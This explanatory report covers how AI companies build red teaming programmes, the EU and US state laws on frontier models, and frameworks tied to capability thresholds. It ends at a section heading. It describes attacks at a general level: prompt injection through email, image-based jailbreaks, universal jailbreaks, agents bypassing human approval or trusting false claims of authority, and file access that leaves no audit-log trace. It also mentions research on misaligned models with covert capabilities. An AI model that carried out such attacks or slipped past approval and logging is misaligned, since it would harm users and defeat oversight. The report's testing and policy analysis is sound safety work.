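# How AI companies set up red teaming programmes before the law requires them

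## What AI red teaming is and which companies must already do it

Red teaming an AI system means attacking or stress-testing it to find harmful or insecure behaviour. The people who do this, the red team, act as an attacker or a difficult user would. They might try to get weapon-making instructions out of a chatbot, or to make a shopping assistant reveal a stranger's address. Some work for the company that built the system, and others are external testers, meaning people or organisations outside the company.

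An operation is one planned exercise on one system, with a scope, a start and an end. A red teaming programme is the standing staff, rules, budget and records that let a company run operations repeatedly. Few companies are legally required to do any of this, and the requirements are new. The European Union's dates from August 2025, and California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) took effect in January 2026.

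### How red teaming differs from similar tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every model. A company might put the same 500 questions about toxic chemicals to three models and count how often each one refuses. The results can be compared across models, and the test is easy to repeat. But the questions stay the same however the model answers, whereas a red teamer who gets a refusal changes approach and tries again. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists benchmarks and red teaming as separate methods. The Code, which the EU offers to developers of the most capable models as a way to comply with its law, also calls for open-ended testing to catch unexpected behaviour.

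Penetration testing looks for ways into computers and networks. A penetration tester might use an unpatched program to reach the server that holds a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that shape its output), without sending the model a question. Penetration testing and AI red teaming have overlapped more since companies began connecting models to email, files and payment tools. A model that follows a malicious instruction in an incoming document can do as much damage as a stolen password, so a red team for such a product needs skills in both.

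An audit checks whether a company's controls and tests work as claimed. For example, an external auditor could pick twenty failures that the company marked as fixed last year and look for proof that someone repeated the attack after each fix. The auditor does not have to run any attacks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but that requirement does not oblige companies to red team.

The term "red teaming" comes from military planning. In Cold War exercises, American officers played the Soviet, or red, side so that planners would face an opponent who did not share their assumptions. The method then spread to computer security. In the 1970s, the US Air Force had small groups, then known as tiger teams, try to break into its own time-sharing computers. By 2022, researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic were publishing studies in which people, or other models, tried to get a language model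 to produce harmful text. Language models are harder to test than computer networks because a model can answer the same request safely nine times and harmfully the tenth, and reasonable people may disagree about whether the tenth answer was harmful.

### The life of a finding

Suppose a retailer wants to launch a shopping assistant that is built on another company's model and can look up orders and issue refunds. The example and its numbers are invented, but the sequence is typical.

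The work starts with a threat model, which states who might cause harm with or through the system, how, and with what result. One entry here is a customer who uses the order lookup to get a stranger's home address. The test plan then specifies which version of the assistant the red team will attack, for how long and with which accounts, and which real data are off limits. It should also define failure in advance, because a product team with a launch date will be tempted to argue about it afterwards.

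In the second week, a tester gets another customer's address in 6 of 40 attempts. This becomes a finding, which is a recorded failure that the red team has demonstrated and someone must fix, accept or dispute. The record must include the exact version tested, the inputs and outputs, and the success rate. Without the rate, an engineer who tries the attack ten times without success may close the finding as a fluke. If the true rate is 15 per cent and the attempts are independent, all ten will fail about one time in five.

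Each finding then gets a severity rating based on how bad the result is, how many people it could reach, and how much skill or access the attacker needs. A leak that any customer could trigger rates high, but the same leak might rate medium if it required an employee's login.

The retailer could fix this by instructing the model to refuse such requests. It would do better to limit the lookup tool to the logged-in user's orders, so that the model has no access to anyone else's. Both measures are safeguards, which are anything that prevents or limits harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits.

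The red team then retests. If forty attempts produce no leak, the rate is almost certainly below the old 15 per cent, but it could still be 1 per cent, since a leak that rare would fail to appear in forty attempts about two times in three. So the team runs more attempts, tries new variants of the attack, and checks that honest customers can still find their own orders.

The last step is the release gate, which a product may not pass until it meets stated conditions, such as having no open findings with a high rating. A named person either accepts the residual risk, which is the risk left after the fixes, or holds the launch.

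Samwald and colleagues describe much the same loop for the most capable models. The developer identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It may proceed only once it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin in case tests understated the model's abilities or attackers later get round the safeguards. Its report to the regulator must justify the decision and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

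### The law as of December 2026

The EU requires certain developers to test their own models by attacking them, while the three American states with frontier AI laws mainly require developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and disclose the results.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". Systemic risk means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the Dresden data protection firm DATUREX, a model is presumed to be this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

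In the United States, the texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, whose final wording comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Most of their duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

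| Law | Who must comply | Testing | Publication and audit | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumption above 10²⁵ operations) | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | No publication duty in the article itself. Developers that follow the Code send a report to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
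| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations); most duties only for large ones | No red teaming by name. Large developers must follow their own published framework for catastrophic risk | Framework; a report with each new model, in which large developers summarise their risk assessments. No outside audit | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models that someone develops, deploys or operates in New York | As in California | As in California. No outside audit | 1 January 2027 |
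| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit and a public, redacted audit report | State filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 for only four months. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules applied to new models from August 2025, but that the Commission could not demand information or order a recall until August 2026.

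Following the voluntary Code is one way to comply. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A provider that has not signed but has a model in scope is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

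The Code is far more useful to a red team than the article, which has a single clause on adversarial testing. Under the Code, written by Samwald and colleagues, signatories must test their safeguards under attack, and test them harder the more the release decision depends on them. Evaluators should get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, with at least 20 business days being appropriate for most risks and methods. The report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability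 Evaluations*, point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means in practice.

The state laws instead hold companies to their own written commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", more often called a frontier safety framework. Among other things, the framework describes how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds (the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards) and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A company that promises red teaming before every release in its framework must therefore do it, but SB 53 doesn't require red teaming from a company that promises only benchmarks. The New York State Senate set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and violations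 include a company's failure to follow its own framework.

This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. New York's law makes that slightly harder by requiring frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a phrase that California's statute lacks. All three states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

There is a serious case for this design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma: regulating too early may entrench the wrong practice, but waiting leaves people exposed. California therefore lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to verify that evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating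 the Frontier* (2026) also favours starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Both arguments depend on someone being able to check what the companies disclose, but neither California nor New York requires an outside auditor to do so.

Illinois is the third state with such a law and goes further than the other two by requiring an independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, and the audit report must assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy online. The audit covers compliance with the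 Act's framework and reporting rules. The auditor does not have to test the model but will presumably want to see records of any red teaming that the company's framework promises. The engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, sets the same maximum penalties as New York and also applies them to a missed audit.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the Illinois law's state filing and whistleblower rules to 2027, and its framework and audits to 2028. The start date for the report due with each new model is less certain. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts it in 2028, but the Act sets no separate date for that duty, so it may well start when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The date matters less for companies that also operate in California, which already requires nearly the same report.

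New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

At the federal level, the 2023 White House commitments were voluntary. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The current framework for government testing of models is also officially voluntary.

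All three state laws also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls far below that threshold, as does the retailer's leaked address. The EU's list of compulsory topics is similar: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories of the Code must also consider other large-scale risks, such as those to public mental health. Much of what red teams look for in ordinary products is therefore outside these laws, even at companies that the laws cover.

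### Companies that have no duty to test

"Before regulation" means something different for each kind of company.

Article 55 already requires developers to test the models it covers, but they can still test their products before the law requires it. Samwald and colleagues say the safety and security chapter covers models, not AI systems, although risk assessments should consider foreseeable system design. If a developer builds a companion app or a coding agent on its own model, a full red team operation on that product goes beyond what the chapter requires.

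Under the state laws, a large developer must do red teaming once its framework promises it. The date to plan for is January 2028, because an auditor who arrives that year will look for records that a company cannot honestly produce after the fact. A company that becomes a large developer later gets 90 days before the Illinois audit duty begins, which is very little time to build a programme from nothing.

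California requires a much less detailed report from frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less. It must cover the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and give a way to contact the developer. These developers must also report critical safety incidents, but they need not publish a framework or summarise any tests. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It added that such companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. These firms could face stricter rules if their revenue rises above $500 million or if the Legislature passes a new law.

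The state laws do not apply to models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable those models are. Any threshold based on computation has this weakness, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. The EU Act at least allows the Commission to amend its threshold for that reason. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

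By far the largest group is companies that build products on other companies' models. SB 53 applies to developers, not to "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools with their customers (MultiState, 2025), and New York and Illinois copied this approach. The retailer with the shopping assistant has no duty to red team under any of the four laws. However, the state definitions count the computation used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run, so a company that heavily retrains another company's very large model may not be exempt and should take legal advice.

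Some product companies will be subject to the EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed those rules. In the meantime, data protection and consumer law apply to the retailer whether or not it has tested its AI system.

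## The case for an in-house team that tests every product

Advocates of in-house product testing think it would be a mistake for the retailer with the shopping assistant to leave red teaming to the company that built the model, because the harm a system does depends on the whole product and on who uses it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one language model used both as a creative writing assistant and to summarise patient records. A mistake in the second product could hurt a patient.

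A product also has parts besides the model, such as databases, filters and plugins (add-ons that connect the model to other services). An attacker can use any of these, and a team that tests only the model will miss how they interact. The advocates therefore want a permanent in-house team, with access to the product's internals, to attack each product before launch. Microsoft has given the fullest account of such a team.

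### How Microsoft's team works

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded Microsoft's AI Red Team in 2018 with cybersecurity experts, who looked for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool the machine learning systems of the time. Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led researchers who studied whether generative models could harm people through misuse or through flaws that developers had overlooked. According to Microsoft, the two groups then merged into one team that assesses both kinds of risk.

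The team had to start again when GPT-4 arrived. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar writes that the team got access to the model in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and found that its tools, list of known failures and procedures no longer worked. Microsoft says dozens of security and responsible-AI experts from across the company spent hundreds of hours probing its Bing chatbot before the February 2023 launch. By 2025, the AI Red Team included specialists in neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology as well as security engineers, and its members were fluent in 17 languages between them.

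The team ran more than 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the mix as 45 per cent apps and features, 24 per cent models, 16 per cent plugins and 15 per cent copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). So about three quarters of the products were systems built around a model.

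The team's threat model has five parts. The system is whatever the team tests, from a bare model to a finished application. The actor is the person the team imitates. The team records the attack in standard computer security terms. Tactics are its stages, techniques are the methods used at each stage, and procedures are the exact steps for repeating it. The weakness is the flaw that lets the attack succeed, and the impact is the harm that follows.

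For an assistant that summarises a user's email, the actor could be a scammer who sends the user a message containing instructions for the assistant, an attack called prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from text they are only supposed to read. The impact could be a malicious link in the summary, and stolen data if the user clicks on it. The team also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident, so the same threat model can cover a chatbot that gives bad advice to someone in distress.

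The team plans an operation by asking what harm the product could do, given its abilities and its users, and then works back to the ways someone could cause that harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this makes useful findings more likely than starting from a list of attacks. The team skips attacks that wouldn't work because the model is too limited, and tries simple methods before elaborate ones, often combining several against different parts of the product. It leaves repairs to the product teams, which have the staff and budget for them. Microsoft recommends several rounds of attack, measurement and repair.

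The paper does not report how many findings the operations produced, how many the product teams fixed, or whether any launch was delayed as a result. Eighty operations make a large programme, but the number alone is weak evidence of how much harm they prevented.

### The eight lessons

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from these operations and illustrate five of them with a full case study.

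1. Understand what the system can do and where people will use it. When the team tested Phi-3, a family of small Microsoft models, the larger versions were generally better at following instructions. That makes a model more useful, but it may also make it easier to talk out of its safety rules. A small model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons, on the other hand, may not need testing for that risk at all.

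2. Simple attacks are often enough. Much academic research uses gradients, which are calculations that show how to change an input in order to change a model's output. They are expensive and usually require full access to the model. In the case study, the team tested a model that accepts both images and text. It usually refused requests for illegal content when they came as text, but often complied when they came in an image. In another operation, the team chained several simple weaknesses in an application and got hold of private user data. Siva Kumar adds in SC Media that when the team searched Reddit, Discord and other forums for attacks in circulation, it found handmade ones everywhere and none of the well-known algorithm-generated kind.

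3. Red teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while new abilities can bring harms that nobody has. The team wanted to know whether a leading model could run a scam by voice, so it connected one to speech software and got it to pursue the scam in spoken conversation. This was a proof of concept, with no figure for how many people would fall for it.

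4. Automation helps to cover more risks. Microsoft had too many products to test entirely by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates attack prompts and scores the answers. There is no separate case study for this lesson.

5. People remain crucial. A language model can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but it is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. Nor can it fully judge how an answer would affect a person in trouble. For the case study, the team held conversations with a chatbot in the role of a user in distress.

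6. "Responsible AI" harms are widespread but hard to measure. Microsoft uses this term for harmful output such as hate speech, self-harm content and stereotypes. The team gave an image generator prompts that mentioned a boss or a secretary without specifying gender, ran them many times and labelled the results by hand. No single picture of a male boss is a failure. The harm lies in the pattern, which a tester can see only across many images, and people may disagree about how strong a pattern is too strong.

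7. Language models amplify old security risks and introduce new ones. An AI application for processing video contained an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video component. An attacker could have used its known flaw to gain greater privileges in the system. The problem had nothing to do with the model.

8. The work will never be complete. Since every system can be broken, the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Microsoft trained Phi-3 this way, by attacking it and repairing it in repeated cycles.

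These cases support whole-product testing less strongly than the paper's emphasis suggests. The team traced the weaknesses in the image and scam cases to the model's safety training, and testing the model alone could have exposed them. Only the FFmpeg flaw and the theft of private data depended on the software around the model. Microsoft's later work on agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks, provides stronger support for testing the whole product.

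### What Microsoft has reported since

The programme has grown quickly. DIGIT puts the number of operations in 2024 at 67. If that figure counts the same thing as the figure of 80, most of the 80 took place that year. The team ran more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

Even so, the team attacks only a small part of what Microsoft releases. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The two periods overlap by only six months, and one operation can cover several products, but neither fact can explain such a large gap between the number of operations and the number of reviews.

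Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that its AI Red Team, which is independent of the product teams, tests the models and products that the company has designated as high risk. The teams that build the rest generally do their own red teaming, with tools and guidance from the experts, and Microsoft reviews the results before launch. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI cloud service, and every Phi release, among those that went through review and red teaming.

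The initial risk rating therefore matters a lot, because a product rated too low will be tested by the people who want to ship it. Microsoft now has employees answer a few factual questions about each product, and software then assigns the requirements. The company says it has added quality controls, but it has not published how often they catch a wrong rating.

Testing by a product team can still change a product. The developers of MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025, first attacked the model without any filters, then added filters and tested again. In a final review, they found that the model could add children to a picture unprompted, for example in a scene of people on a trampoline. They made the filter stricter, accepting that it would also block some harmless images.

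Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and manages calendars, went through a stricter review because it can act on a user's behalf. The AI Red Team helped identify its main risks, and the product team ran custom tests for them. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

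That same month, the red team reported that human approval was the safeguard it had bypassed most consistently in agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revises a list of agent failures that the team drew up in 2025, largely from interviews and threat modelling. After twelve months of red teaming deployed agents, the team added seven types of failure, including tampered add-ons, agents that trust another agent's false claims about its authority, and misleading material that builds up over a long session. Users may also stop reading approval requests if they see too many. The report does not say whether Cowork was among the agents tested, and it describes frequencies only in words such as "very high".

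This is the best evidence for testing whole products. A bare model has no approval step to bypass and no second agent to deceive, so testing it alone cannot reveal these failures. Microsoft draws the same conclusion and calls for tests that follow tasks from start to finish.

Inside access has limits too, even for Microsoft, which has the best-documented in-house team. Outside researchers, not Microsoft's own testers, discovered that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* conceded that many of the highest-risk failures require expertise, languages or regional knowledge that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own". The company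 announced gifts to 18 university labs and a network of specialists who can join its operations. The gifts seem modest; NYU received $25,000 (NYU, 2026).

### What NVIDIA, Google and Salesforce chose differently

NVIDIA places its AI red team under information security, the department that protects the company's computers and data, because that department already has the tools, network access and working methods the team needs. The team works under the company's governance, risk and compliance rules, which set security requirements for every system. It combines offensive security professionals with data scientists, and NVIDIA reports that both groups learn from working together, with security staff contributing to academic papers and data scientists receiving credit for finding software vulnerabilities.

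The team examines the whole life of a machine learning system, from the first idea to the system's retirement. It treats an unprotected store of training data or a development tool with no password as a target, just as it does a chatbot. This work goes deeper into the company's infrastructure than a test of a finished product would. The team also checks for abuse and bias, partly so that security staff who have never dealt with such problems learn to consider them.

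However, the three main risks NVIDIA wants its team to find are all risks to NVIDIA itself, namely technical compromise, damage to its reputation, and breaches of rules that could lead to fines or lost business. The team could easily give low priority to a harm to users that attracts no publicity and breaks no rule, whereas Microsoft's threat model includes such harm as an impact in its own right.

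Google's AI red team concentrates on security. When Google introduced the team in 2023, it said the members had the expertise for complex technical attacks on AI systems, whereas Microsoft advises trying simple attacks first. Most people who misuse a chatbot will use simple attacks they find on a forum, but a company that expects foreign intelligence services to target it also has reason to practise difficult ones.

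Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, runs its tests from a responsible-AI team instead. Product teams fill in a form describing what the product will do and its existing safeguards. Responsible-AI product managers decide whether the product needs closer review, and if so they write a Product Ethics Review that lists the possible harms. Testing specialists then design the tests with the product team, report bugs, write a report for leadership, and test again after the fixes. People who have to label harmful output may get mental health protections.

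Salesforce's main concern is that other teams should be able to repeat a test. It recommends giving each test item its own identifier, letting many people read the data but few edit it, and building products so that software can send them hundreds of inputs. Repeatable tests make it easy to check whether a fix worked, but they are also more like benchmarks, which can miss problems nobody thought to include. The data should also match the product's use. To test a tool that summarises customer service calls, a team might use sales calls if it had nothing better, but not the transcript of a cooking video. Salesforce admits that it sometimes improvises its data and that some of its test plans lack detail.

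The Salesforce model is probably the easiest for a company like the retailer to copy, since it starts with a form and a few people who can read it critically. But it would not have found the FFmpeg flaw unless someone on the team knew how to look for that kind of flaw.

### The objection that red teaming is too narrow

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that the AI industry has adopted the name "red teaming" but lost much of its purpose. Military red teams challenged the assumptions behind a plan, whereas most AI red teams look for technical flaws in a model the company has already built. The AI teams pay little attention to how the product fits into people's lives, or to the decisions and incentives that shaped it.

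In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues asked in the title of a paper whether red teaming for generative AI was a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater is a display of safety that does little to reduce risk. Majumdar and colleagues cite that paper for the lack of agreement on what red teaming should cover, how to organise it and how to judge the results. Without such agreement, a company can run a narrow test, announce that it has red teamed its product, and let the public assume the testing was thorough.

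Suppose the retailer's assistant leaks no addresses and follows its instructions perfectly, but the company has instructed it to make refunds hard to get and has dismissed the staff who handled complaints. The red team attacks the assistant for a month and finds nothing wrong. Customers still lose money they are owed, and those who struggle with written English probably lose the most. Managers caused this harm through decisions they made before there was anything to test, and nobody asked the red team to question those decisions.

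Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to work at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. During design, it would ask whether people might rely on the system too much. After launch, it would watch for slow changes in the system's behaviour. At retirement, it would check what happens to the stored data and to the users who must move elsewhere. Lawyers, managers and specialists in the field would take part alongside engineers. The paper also cites research that most employees who do red teaming have limited knowledge of language, culture, law and ethics, and that most testing is in English only.

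Microsoft's lessons partly answer this criticism, and it would be unfair to describe its red team as looking only for "technical flaws in models". Bullwinkel and colleagues also reject tests that look only at the model, and Majumdar and colleagues cite them on that point. The AI Red Team considers where people will use a product before it decides what to attack, imitates ordinary users, and employs social scientists and speakers of many languages. The distress and gender-bias cases have little to do with hacking.

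The case is weaker for social harms. Siva Kumar concedes that the industry handles traditional security failures better than psychosocial harms because it has dealt with security failures for longer. Microsoft researchers have found "significant validity gaps" in common red teaming metrics, so a reassuring number may not measure what it appears to. Even a team with the right people does not yet have a reliable way to tell whether a chatbot is good for a lonely user over six months.

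The lessons barely cover the decision to build a product. Microsoft gives that question to another group, which reviews "sensitive uses" of AI and has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. A product goes to this group if it could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. This review is much closer to what Majumdar and colleagues have in mind, whether or not Microsoft calls it red teaming. But an assistant that makes refunds hard to get would probably meet none of those criteria.

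There is also a reason to keep a red team's job narrow, which is that a small team that must question everything from the business case to the deletion of old data may do none of it well. NVIDIA defines its red team's scope partly to stop the team from straying beyond machine learning systems. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not carry over to AI. They also report no trial in which a broader programme found more problems or prevented more harm than a narrow one.

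Their objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a passed red team test as proof that a product is harmless, but a weaker reason to make the red team answer every question about the product. The retailer needs someone, perhaps a lawyer or the head of customer service, with the authority to reject the refund policy before the engineers start work. The red team can then concentrate on attacking the assistant.

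## The case for tying tests to dangerous-capability thresholds

A red team could attack the retailer's shopping assistant for months without testing for the danger that most worries the largest developers. If the underlying model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, every product built on it carries that ability to some degree, and anyone who steals the model's weights can use the ability outside any product. Advocates of capability thresholds argue that the gravest harms come from what a model can do, so they start with the model. They say a developer should decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous under ordinary protections, test whether the model has them, and choose safeguards based on the results.

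The approach also lets developers avoid applying heavy protection to weaker models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its first set of such rules in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, lists twelve developers with frontier safety frameworks. Microsoft and NVIDIA are among them, so a company can support this approach and still run a product red team.

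### From a chosen risk to a decision

The developer first chooses a risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its strictest treatment for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to undo. A biological attack meets these criteria, but a chatbot misleading customers about refunds does not, so the product team should handle it.

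The next step is to define the threat model. In the first risk in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, gets substantial help from the model in making or obtaining a known kind of chemical or biological weapon, and in using it. The damage is potentially catastrophic. Testers need this much detail to know whom to imitate, because a model that impresses a virologist may still be of little use to a novice who has never worked in a laboratory.

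The threshold sets the level of capability in the threat model that counts as dangerous. Its wording, such as "significantly help", is usually too loose to measure, so the developer also picks tests and cut-off scores to stand in for it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, fitting two years of progress into one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, a normal year multiplies the total by 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled year by 9 × 9 = 81.

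Testers then measure the ability with the safeguards removed. When a model refuses to discuss pathogens, testers can't tell whether it could answer, and someone who stole the weights could train it to stop refusing. So the developer tests a version that does not refuse, gives it tools, and tries to get its best performance. A less thorough test could wrongly place a dangerous model below the threshold. Benchmarks, long questioning by experts, and trials that compare people working with and without the model all help.

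If the model crosses the threshold, or comes too close to tell, the red team attacks the system with its safeguards switched on. The aim is to find out how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from the system. One harmful answer may matter little when a weapon would require hundreds. Developers worry more about a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around the safeguards for nearly any question on the topic.

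The results go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, into eight claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the threat modelling is sufficient. A reader who rejects one claim can see which conclusions depend on it. The report also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment is about Anthropic's own models.

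No AI company has a safety case of the kind regulators expect for a nuclear reactor. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new kinds of complexity.

Whoever then decides what to do with the model has more options than releasing or withholding it. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's public report on how it tested the model and what it found, explains that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It released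 the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and offered it to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser filters.

### What the three frameworks require

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and in May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which relates them to Californian and European law. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

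| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities covered | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; a combined category for misalignment and AI research |
| Levels | One threshold for each ability | "High" and "Critical" | "Critical capability levels", plus "tracked" levels in some areas since April 2026 |
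| What a crossed threshold triggers | For known weapons, filters, access controls, continual red teaming and tighter security. For novel weapons, protections at least as strong over a wider range of uses | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development as well | A review of the safety case before an external launch, and before large internal uses for advanced AI research |
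| Who does the red teaming | Staff, an automated system and bug bounty participants | Staff, with outside parties when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Staff, with outside parties "where required or appropriate" |

The companies' lists of risks differ more than one might expect. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, although the company tests for them and filters related requests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main framework in 2025 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, chose to handle it through terms of service and monitoring. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its list five months later. But OpenAI's newer governance document has risk tiers for manipulation, presumably because the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to cover it.

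OpenAI's cyber threshold has already triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. In August 2026 the company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, so crossing a threshold can add considerably to computing needs even when the release goes ahead.

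Anthropic has given the most specific account of its red teaming. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of matching the combined ability of participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they report) to find jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on 6 October. The company had built an automated red teaming system and compared its results with those of bounties run between April and September. The measure is useful, and few companies have anything like it. But Anthropic assessed its own work, and the comparison covered only the filters against biological weapons.

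Google DeepMind has published less about who does its red teaming and what they test. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tracked levels and a higher security standard, but finds that the governance section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision in May 2025

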